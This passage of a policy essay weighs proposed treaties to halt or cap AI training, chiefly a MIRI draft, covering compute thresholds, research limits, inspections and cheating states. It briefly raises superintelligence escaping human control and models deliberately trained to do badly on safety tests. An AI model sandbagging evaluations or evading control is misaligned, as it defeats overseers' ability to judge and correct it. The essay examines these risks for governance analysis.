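He also doubts that a superintelligence could do almost anything instantly, and worries more about unplanned social effects and a gradual loss of human control. A treaty written to stop one runaway system could be poorly suited to those problems. It might restrict training for decades while people slowly handed over their decisions to models it had always allowed.

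An early rule could restrict the wrong thing. If governments had capped AI in 2020, they might well have capped the number of parameters, then a common measure of a model's size. Developers later found that smaller models trained on more data often do better. The cap would have blocked some large, mediocre models and allowed smaller, better ones. A national legislature can correct such a mistake by itself, but amending a treaty usually takes the consent of many governments.

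The MIRI draft includes a fast procedure for changing its limits, which weakens the objection that a treaty would adapt too slowly but leaves companies with less certainty. Waiting until the problem is clearer, as Ball prefers, would make monitoring harder.

Carlsmith's idea of "building the brakes" falls somewhere in between. He wants humanity to have the option of restraining AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. For example, a treaty could have states count their chips and prepare inspections now, then decide later whether to halt. This would commit states to far fewer guesses than an immediate halt and should be easier for someone with Ball's views to accept. Kratsios would presumably still refuse, because he objects to international control itself.

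### Approval would favour big firms and powerful states

In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that AI policy focused on safety and speculative risks entrenches the companies already in the lead and keeps developing countries from participating fully in the AI economy. Part of the argument about companies is that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If getting a training run approved cost $2 million in lawyers, paperwork and delay, that would be 0.02% of a year's revenue for a company with $10 billion and 20% for a start-up with $10 million.

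Supporters of a treaty can reply that the MIRI draft bans the largest training runs for everyone, so the largest companies lose the most. Aguirre even expects start-ups to benefit from an end to the race to build larger models.

But that reply leaves out the models that the large companies already have. The owners of the dozens of existing models above the draft's training limit could keep selling them, while a newcomer could not lawfully train anything as large. Because research into better methods would also be restricted, newcomers would struggle to catch up that way. OpenAI or Google might lose its next product but keep a protected market for its current one. Governments could make the owners license these models at regulated prices, but then the treaty would also need a price regulator. A halt therefore seems a poor deal for newcomers, and this is perhaps its most underrated drawback.

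Small countries would have a similar complaint. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors from the United States or China could stop a medium-sized training run, so a company in Brazil would depend on the goodwill of two foreign governments. To some extent it already does. Business Standard reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data-centre operators in Brazil and four Asian countries to get American licences for some dealings in advanced chips, to keep China from using the chips remotely. A treaty could at least give such countries a published procedure and a way to appeal if it were drafted to do so, but the two powers have little reason to offer these protections.

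### Enforcement would concentrate power

A worldwide limit works only if somebody knows where the chips are and what people are doing with them. Kratsios warns that centralised management in the name of safety raises the risk that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". McBride and Thierer think inspectors would need deep access to models, datasets and secret code, and they doubt that anyone would grant it, given the commercial and military interests involved.

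Carlsmith makes this worry more precise. He distinguishes "red-lighting", or halting all further progress, from "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough. A treaty that only red-lights is simpler, but it provides no way to resume progress. To green-light anything, an international institution would have to evaluate new AI systems, which would be hard to do without sharing algorithms and other secrets among its members. Green-lighting would also make AI development more centralised. A treaty that adds an approval process to leave more room for innovation may therefore need more powerful institutions.

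Supporters reply that racing concentrates power too. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, said that anyone who managed to build and control a superintelligence would be enormously powerful. This worries him separately from the risk of extinction. An inspectorate that can shut down data centres is less frightening than a company or government with a controllable superintelligence and no rival.

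That comparison favours a treaty only if someone is likely to build such a system soon. The inspectorate would have its powers from the first day, whether or not superintelligence was close. Governments could reduce the danger by letting inspectors stop training but not train anything themselves, and by making them answer to courts. Authoritarian members would be unlikely to offer their citizens the same protection.

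### Honest states would fall behind

McBride and Thierer mainly argue that nations would cheat. They write that nations break treaties that get in the way of their security or prosperity. They expect democracies to keep their word while authoritarian states use the time to catch up or race ahead. The United States would then have given up its lead without becoming safer. They mention that China refused to sign even a non-binding document on military AI.

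McBride and Thierer also think cheating would be easier with AI than with nuclear weapons. Nuclear programmes often need parts that are scarce, expensive or hard to move, so inspectors know what to look for. Training the best AI models is also expensive, but they expect the cost to fall rapidly. Trump shares the basic concern and says he does not want to cede America's edge to China. President Xi Jinping did little to reassure him in a speech in Shenzhen that called for wider adoption of AI and described it as an engine of growth.

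If Miotti is right that superintelligence is in no country's interest, a state that broke the treaty to build it would be endangering itself. How much this deters a government depends on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Suppose it counts losing control of AI as ten times as bad as winning the race would be good. If everyone else keeps the treaty, cheating is worth the risk only when the chance of losing control is below one in eleven. If the government expects its rivals to cheat anyway, its own restraint removes much less of the danger, and it may be tempted to race even when the chance of losing control is higher than that.

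Treaty supporters therefore need governments to believe both that superintelligence is quite likely to escape control and that inspectors would catch a rival cheating in time. McBride and Thierer doubt that inspectors would, and they give little weight to the risk of losing control. They describe AI mostly as a source of economic and military advantage, and if that is right, governments would almost always be tempted to cheat.

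The Soviet Union destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under one treaty but ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme in breach of another. McBride and Thierer therefore go too far when they write that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", though they would be right to scorn a treaty that relied on trust.

### Resilience as an alternative

Some critics of a halt want governments to do a great deal about AI, but not mainly by slowing it down. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They think the pace of the transformation will depend more on people and organisations than on the models. They criticise both those who treat slower progress as the main way to stay safe and those who defend existing institutions as if nothing should change. In the Knight Institute's *AI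 as Normal Technology*, two of them had already objected to viewing AI as something like a separate species and compared it to electricity and the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether testing could become faster too, for instance through computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change, rather than concluding, as many people do, that AI won't help much. On this view, a treaty restricts drug discovery, which is already moving quickly, and does nothing to speed up clinical trials.

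They propose relying on resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than on restraint. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when a bad actor has one. Many of these defences would be worth having with or without a treaty, since a hospital that can keep running after a cyberattack is better off no matter who launched it.

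However, resilience depends on people surviving to recover. It suits cyberattacks, fraud and lost jobs much better than it suits a system that could defeat every defence at once. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that superintelligence would easily overcome the obstacles that slow everything else, and they have begun testing how close AI is to improving itself. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. That is some evidence against imminent runaway self-improvement, but the tests cover only the models available at the time, and the team plans to repeat them as models improve.

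Kapoor and colleagues do allow that slowing change can give society valuable time. Carlsmith warns that clumsy restraint could provoke a political backlash or create an "overhang", in which progress accumulates during a pause and then reaches an unprepared society all at once. A society that used the pause to strengthen its institutions would have less to fear from an overhang. Neither position rules out a short or conditional halt combined with extensive work on resilience, but the decades-long halt in the MIRI draft would be much harder to reconcile with what Kapoor and colleagues want.

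### The facts in dispute

The two sides also differ over values, such as how much risk to accept for the sake of faster cures. But much of their disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could at least partly answer:

- How likely are people to lose control of a superintelligence, and would smaller, survivable accidents give warning first?
- Can a limit on computation stop superintelligence without stopping most useful new models, and for how many years before better methods defeat it?
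- How much of AI's future benefit depends on more capable general-purpose models, and how much on wider use of the models people already have?
- How often does research that looks relevant only to general AI turn out to matter in medicine or other sciences?
- Could an international body loosen its limits when the evidence changed, or would it only ever tighten them?
- Would newcomers be able to compete with companies that trained their models before the limits took effect?
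- Could inspectors catch a cheating state before it gained a decisive lead, and how many commercial secrets would they have to see?
- Do the leaders of the United States and China believe that superintelligence would endanger their own governments?

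## Whether a limit on training can separate superintelligence from useful AI

Nobody has a test that can identify a superintelligence before anyone trains it, so the treaty drafts mostly limit the size of training runs. Under such a limit, whether a project is allowed depends on how much computation it uses and only indirectly on its purpose. Useful AI systems need anywhere from very little computation to a great deal.

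### The MIRI draft's training rules

Article II of the MIRI draft defines the terms and sets the numbers, and Article IV turns them into obligations. A "training run" is any process that adjusts a model's parameters. That includes the main run, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data), reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its better attempts) and large searches for the best settings. The rules depend on the size of the run:

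- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval and report nothing.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the run before it starts, get approval and use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states must forbid the run.
- For post-training, the ban starts lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training.

In the middle band, Scher and colleagues would have a developer report all its training code and data and the estimated FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would then visit the data centre, and both would have to approve the run in writing. A company could not use a new training technique at this scale until the treaty's technical body had added it to the list. That body could also ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

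*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, has the same numbers but treats 30 days of silence from the inspecting agency as approval, although the agency can extend the deadline. Whether silence means approval or refusal matters a lot to a start-up spending its investors' money while it waits.

The separate limit on post-training exists because people have already downloaded many of the models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments can't get those copies back, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop anyone from modifying them heavily. Neither article has a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so a developer might try to split one large run into many small ones.

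The draft has a more careful rule for counting operations. Developers can train with numbers of different precision, and chips do 8-bit arithmetic faster than 16-bit. Scher and colleagues would count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not lower its total by switching to less precise numbers.

### Why computation stands in for ability

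Unlike a model's abilities, the computation needed to train it is easy to work out beforehand. For the kind of model behind chatbots, a common rule of thumb is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a small piece of data, such as part of a word. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how the parameter should change. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese general-purpose model from December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on about 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite. GPT-3, OpenAI's best model in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. That works out to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would put it in the middle band.

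The link between computation and danger is much looser. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) breaks it into three steps. More computation tends to lower a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data. Lower loss tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk. The first step follows fairly regular patterns, known as scaling laws. The second is less regular, because a particular ability can improve suddenly, or appear to, while the loss falls smoothly. The third depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that training computation is a "very crude proxy for risk", though they prefer it to anything else a regulator can measure early.

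### Five projects under the draft

The limit would not restrict a hospital that trains a small classifier to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at full speed for a week. Even if the classifier needed all of that, it would use less than 2% of the computation that requires approval. The hospital would have to try more than fifty week-long variations in a single search before it came near the limit. Scher and colleagues also worry that their definition of AI is too broad and should exclude obviously safe systems such as image recognition.

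A start-up that adapts an existing model would come closer to the limits. Suppose it trains Llama-3 70B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on legal contracts. Each token takes about 6 × 70 billion, or 4.2 × 10¹¹, FLOP. Three passes through 500 million tokens of contracts would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well within the range that needs no approval. The start-up would need approval only above about 24 billion tokens, roughly the text of 180,000 novels, and the ban would apply at about 240 billion.

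More ambitious post-training would reach or exceed the draft's limit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the original training of Llama-3 70B took just under 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computation as the main run, and up to 14% in the largest case they knew of. For Llama-3 70B, 1% is just under 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the draft's limit.

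Some developers now use a larger share. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, from V3 mostly through reinforcement learning, which added roughly 10²⁴ FLOP by Scher and colleagues' rounded figures. That is probably several times what the draft would allow, so a start-up could teach an old model the language of contracts but probably could not make it a much better reasoner.

Biology models can be large enough for the ban to apply. EvolutionaryScale reported about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version of ESM3, which generates proteins. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which comes to 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb. Scientists could keep using both models but would need an exemption to train a new one of that size. The draft lists medical technology as a candidate for exemption, so they would have a reasonable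 case. They might still be refused for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, since a model that designs proteins or genomes might also help someone design a pathogen. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required reports on biology models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Many biology tools are much smaller than general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised ones need about a hundredth of the computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took an estimated 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and would have needed no approval. But biology models may grow. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found little research on whether such models reliably improve with size, but OpenAI later saw scaling laws similar to those of language models when it built GPT-4b micro, a protein model from the GPT family. If other biology models scale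 the same way, more biologists will want training runs above the limit.

A new general-purpose model trained with as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal, because it would use three times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. With approval and using only listed methods, a developer could stay within the limit by training the same design on about 4.5 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, a developer might have matched DeepSeek-V3 within the limit by the end of 2025. The draft therefore leaves room for new general-purpose models, but they would resemble the leading models of a few years ago more than those of 2026.

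The training rules don't apply to a company that only runs an existing chatbot, whatever the size of the model. If the company regularly retrains the chatbot on customers' conversations, it is doing post-training and has to count the FLOP. It would also need a monitored data centre to run the model on more than 16 H100s.

### The gap between the limit and today's frontier

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the MIRI draft's limit. A thousand H100s running at full speed would reach the limit in 12 days but would need 16 years to train Grok 4. Developers seldom publish their training figures, but Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

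The draft's limit falls among the models people already use, rather than between today's AI and superintelligence, and it would have blocked every leading chatbot of the past few years. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a safety margin, because methods may improve and they don't know where the danger starts. With current methods, they expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe. But most of the general-purpose models that companies would want to build next fall within that margin, and nobody knows how much of it is necessary.

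It's also unclear how many projects would fall in the band that needs approval. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections. Many of the developers are probably small and little known, and they would have the most trouble hosting two foreign inspectors.

### Higher and stricter limits

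Other proposals would affect the same five projects very differently. Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also starts its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but requires regulation from 10²¹, a tenth of the MIRI draft's lower threshold. More importantly, it bans possessing or using a model above the 10²⁴ limit, as well as developing one. Article II contains no exception for existing models, so companies would have to switch off nearly all of today's leading chatbots, and the start-up could not keep its copy of Llama-3 70B.

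The 2023 treaty also bans any system that meets its definition of human-level AI or superintelligence, however little computation the system uses. This ban could cover a dangerous model that stayed below the numerical limit. But the treaty defines human-level AI as AI that performs at a human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", which describes many models that people already use at work. A court might find it hard to explain why the ban did not cover them.

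Aguirre's limits are far looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists them as 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for running a model. The second figure is about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. All five projects and Grok 4 fit easily under his training cap.

| Project | Training FLOP | MIRI draft | 2023 treaty | Aguirre's caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small medical image classifier | Under 2 × 10²⁰ | Free | Free | Under the cap |
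| Start-up adapting Llama-3 70B | About 6 × 10²⁰ of new training | Free, but needs approval above 10²² and banned above 10²³ | Banned, because the original model is too large | Under the cap |
| New biology model the size of Evo 2 | About 2 × 10²⁴ | Banned without an exemption | Banned | Under the cap |
| New general-purpose model the size of DeepSeek-V3 | About 3 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned | Under the cap |
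| Running an existing chatbot | None | Free of the training rules | Banned if the model took more than 10²⁴ | Lawful within the cap on running |

Of the three, Aguirre's numbers most clearly separate the next frontier models from everything else. But his training cap is only twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so at the usual rate of growth the frontier would have passed it by about the end of 2025. The cap also works only if nobody can build a superintelligence with less than 10²⁷ FLOP, which becomes less likely as methods improve. If the trend that Scher and colleagues cite continued, training that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Unless something slows the improvement of methods, choosing between the two limits partly means choosing when to accept tight restrictions.

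### Whether the proxy is good enough

In 2024, governments were using compute thresholds to decide which developers had to report and test their models. The main argument about these thresholds was between Hooker on one side and Heim and Koessler on the other. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She objects that no government had justified the threshold it chose, and that smaller models were routinely beating much larger ones thanks to better data and training.

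She points out that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. By the rule of thumb, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and about 7 × 10²³ for Llama-3 8B. The MIRI draft would therefore have banned Falcon, while inspectors could have approved Llama-3 8B even though it is the better model.

Hooker also warns that a loosely specified measure encourages evasion. The 2023 treaty, for example, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Most large training runs now use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a developer could argue that they contain hardly any FLOP under the treaty's definition. The MIRI draft's counting rule closes this loophole. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing regulation still relies on figures that developers report themselves.

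Her alternatives don't transfer well to a treaty. One is a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year. This makes sense for reporting, because officials would always look at the largest models. A ban set this way would tighten every year without anyone deciding to tighten it. If governments forbade the largest 5% of models this year, next year's largest would be smaller, and the rule would forbid the top 5% of those. Her other suggestion, an index that combines several measures of risk, would be more informative, but regulators can't score a model's performance before it exists.

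Heim and Koessler agree that computation is a poor measure of risk but want to keep it as a first filter. Regulators would use FLOP to find the few models worth examining, test what those models can do, and only then decide what to require. The EU's AI Act works roughly like this. It presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk but lets the developer present evidence that it doesn't.

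Heim and Koessler also propose, sensibly, that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. The MIRI draft does nearly the reverse, attaching the strictest possible requirement to a threshold far below the frontier. Even in 2024, when the frontier was much lower, Heim and Koessler thought a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP was the most likely to catch harmless models.

Scher and colleagues reply by pointing to the risk of extinction and to a practical problem. A filter followed by tests works well for deciding whether a company may release a model, but not for deciding whether it may train one, unless somebody tests the model partway through training.

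Newer work strengthens part of Hooker's case. Her essay mentions that a model can do better if it uses more computation while answering, and developers have since relied on this heavily. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. If so, a model just within the MIRI draft's limit could do things that would otherwise need a hundred times as much training.

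Using more computation to run a model can probably improve its results only up to a point. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model as weak as GPT-4 might benefit little from 100,000 times the usual computation, because the gains level off until researchers find better techniques. Still, a training limit now restricts ability less than it did in 2024. This benefits ordinary users, since smaller lawful models would be more useful, but it also gives governments a reason to regulate how people run models, which supporters of the MIRI draft hope to avoid.

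A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year if training keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that by the end of 2028, developers will have trained 165 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 with more than 10²⁶. The EU's rules would add paperwork for these models, but a ban at 10²⁴ would deprive people of them, and that loss would grow each year.

### Limits set by tested ability

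The obvious alternative is to limit what models can do, which AI companies already try to do in their safety policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's tests in 2026 show that capability levels can make distinctions that a FLOP limit cannot. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With its usual safeguards off, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has a separate threshold for self-improvement, and it judged that neither of two models in an August update to the GPT-5.6 series reached even the "High" level. A treaty modelled on these policies could forbid models that are good at improving AI and allow models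 that excel at mathematics or translation. This would be much closer to what supporters of a ban say they want.

By the time anyone can test a finished model, however, somebody could already steal it or decide to use it. Testers can also miss things. Heim and Koessler point out that proving a model lacks an ability is hard, since small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer a lot. Today the companies both write the thresholds and run many of the tests. States that don't trust each other would need a shared set of tests and some assurance that nobody had trained a model to do badly on them.

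Testing during training would solve part of this problem. A treaty could let developers go well beyond 10²⁴ FLOP in stages, with inspectors testing the model at each stage and stopping the run if it showed a forbidden ability. The MIRI draft already gives its technical body the necessary powers, but only for runs below the ban's threshold. Extending those powers to larger runs would allow many of the general-purpose models that the draft now forbids. However, a forbidden ability could appear between two tests, or a model could become dangerous after further post-training or when given more computation at run time. More frequent tests would reduce the first risk but not the second.

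### When a general-purpose model does specialised work

Exemptions for medicine and similar fields depend on officials being able to tell application-specific AI from general-purpose AI. Protein design used to be a good example of a job for specialised models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that the company's general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code.

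In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five targets in the body. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, which also cites a 19% success rate for RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised model, from its original paper. The two experiments were separate, so the comparison is loose. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences for its shapes and to choose which candidates to test.

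The general-purpose models did better at redesigning the parts of antibodies that bind to a target. Of 182 new sequences for small antibodies, 70% bound to their target. On a computer benchmark for building proteins around a required structure, an internal OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that kind of design. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, adds that GPT-6.2 scored 93% at fitting small molecules into proteins, against 50% for the specialised DiffDock-L. It also lists OpenAI's caveats: the models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, they may have memorised some of the benchmarks, and binding to a target is only one early step toward a drug.

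These results make it hard to exempt a model on the basis of its purpose. OpenAI could truthfully describe its next general-purpose model as a tool for designing medicines, even though the same model would also write software, plan and find security flaws. If inspectors exempted any model with a medical purpose, every frontier company could use the exemption to keep training. Inspectors would need to examine the model itself, including its training data and what else it can do. A model trained only on protein sequences cannot write a persuasive email or hack a bank, so it carries little risk of becoming a superintelligence even if it takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It could still be dangerous in biology, but governments could regulate that separately.

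Under a treaty, scientists could therefore still realistically use specialised models for protein design, and existing general-purpose models could help build them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026, was already very good at reproducing published biology AI tools and at protein design. A laboratory could use such a model to code a small specialised one, then train it without needing permission.

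The laboratory would lose the benefit of the next general-purpose model. On a test of ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, oaoage reports that GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and GPT-6.2 scored 0.57. Biologists got that improvement because OpenAI trained a better general-purpose model, which an exemption limited to biology models would not have allowed.

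## Whether AI research itself must be restricted

A compute threshold limits how much computation a developer can use, but not how well the developer uses it. As researchers find better methods, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, whether in a lawful training run or an illegal one on a few hidden chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". A treaty that adopts their proposal could harm basic research the most.

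### What better methods do to a limit

The best-known estimate of how fast methods improve comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the year. In the equation, a newer model performs as though it had more parameters and more data than it really has. The size of that bonus implies that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months means a fall of nearly threefold a year, so as a rule of thumb:

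FLOP needed after t years ≈ FLOP needed now ÷ 3ᵗ

At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years. Under the MIRI draft, a developer could then train a model as capable as today's largest lawful model without reporting it.

Hidden chips become more useful at the same rate. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which is longer than most cheats would wait. After two years of progress, the same job would need a ninth of the computation and take about 81 days.

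Governments could leave research alone and lower the chip limit instead. To keep pace with research, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to look for gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this could work and think it would be wrong to try. Most people who use or build AI would probably be better off if a treaty restricted a few thousand researchers than if it eventually restricted their own machines.

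### How fast methods really improve

The threefold figure is uncertain, and most newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models directly and found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, by a method it calls "quite unreliable". The highest overall estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures only how quickly developers match an ability that some model already has. That estimate relies on subjective weights, and catching up is presumably easier than leading because latecomers can copy.

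Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also leans toward a fast rate, perhaps tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a ban on new algorithms would miss much of the progress it was meant to stop. The version of the treaty text from If Anyone Builds It covers data work by defining "methods used to create frontier models" to include choosing and generating data, but not writing better prompts. However, many ordinary companies clean and generate data for their own small models, so limits on data methods would affect far more people than limits on algorithms.

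Evidence also suggests that progress has been slower for small training runs. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known improvements from a small modern model and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other published innovations added less than another tenfold. Most of the remainder seems to come from improvements that help large runs more, above all the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer. In their tests, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of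 every eight.

This is somewhat reassuring about hidden chips. It also suggests that a limit on training would slow the improvement of methods, because some ideas help only in runs above the limit. But 16 H100s can perform 10¹⁸ FLOP in about a minute. The runs that worry treaty drafters are ten thousand to a million times larger, so Forethought's slower rate probably understates the problem.

| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP to become 10²² | Two-year run on 16 H100s, after two years of progress |
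|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (Forethought, very small runs) | 7.2 years | 203 days |
| 3 times (rule of thumb from Ho and colleagues) | 4.2 years | 81 days |
| 10 times (median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 2 years | 7 days |
| 60 times (MIRI, catching up) | 1.1 years | 5 hours |

Whether a treaty needs research limits therefore depends a lot on how long it is meant to last. With threefold progress a year, a run at the MIRI draft's limit would match Grok 4, which took 500 times as much computation, after about 5.7 years. With sixtyfold progress a year, it would take 18 months. If the lower estimates are right, a halt of a year or two could probably work with few limits on research, but a halt lasting decades would need more of them at every rate of progress in the table.

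In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) takes a stricter view and expects governments to need some research limits for any halt longer than a few months. That seems right if the highest estimates of the rate of progress are correct, and too cautious if the lowest are. However, progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of average progress. Another idea like that could make a limit on computation ineffective before anyone had time to lower it.

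### What Article VIII restricts

The research that Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict includes:

- better ways of training general-purpose models, if they would significantly raise ability or dramatically reduce the computation needed
- decentralised training, which spreads one run across many small sites outside monitored data centres, and methods designed to get around the thresholds
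- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The draft names medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

A Research Controls division, part of the treaty's technical body, would sort restricted work into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research, but their government would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. States would have to stop "prohibited" research, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The draft doesn't assign the listed topics to these classes, so a scientist could not tell whether work on a new training method would be allowed under monitoring and review or could lead to a criminal charge.

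Researchers could ask the division where the boundary lies and request changes. But in the version from If Anyone Builds It, the emergency procedure for changing the training limits also applies to this boundary, so a lawful project could become illegal during an experiment.

The wording is also open to interpretation. The article speaks of "dramatically" reducing computation, while Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. These two standards would affect a university department very differently. Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual improvements saved less than half the computation, which few people would call dramatic. If ten such improvements each cut the computation by a third and their effects multiplied, together they would cut it nearly sixtyfold. In practice the gains overlap,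 and one set of changes that should have produced a 21.7-fold gain produced only a 7.9-fold gain.

Their results also offer some support for the narrower standard. They attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. A ban that stopped only the biggest advances might therefore stop most of the progress. But somebody would have to recognise a big advance before anyone had developed it, which would have been difficult with the transformer because it began as a way to translate text.

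The limits on chips would also affect people who never train AI models, because a ban on more efficient designs would keep the cost of electricity for chatbots and agents higher than it would otherwise be. Scher and colleagues want this ban because efficient chips use less power, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. If the halt lasted decades, the ban could be one of the most expensive parts of the draft for ordinary users.

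### How Article IX would check on researchers

Each state would need an agency that keeps in touch with scientists in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The United States and China could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it. The scientist's own government would monitor the interviews for misconduct. Officials could also track where these people work. The two countries could place auditors inside selected organisations, including former AI companies and projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research, which could easily include a drug-discovery company that trains unusually large models.

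Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the relevant group is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the most relevant chip companies employ around a million. Two large governments could manage regular interviews with 5,000 people, but interviewing 70,000 would amount to permanent inspection of an academic field.

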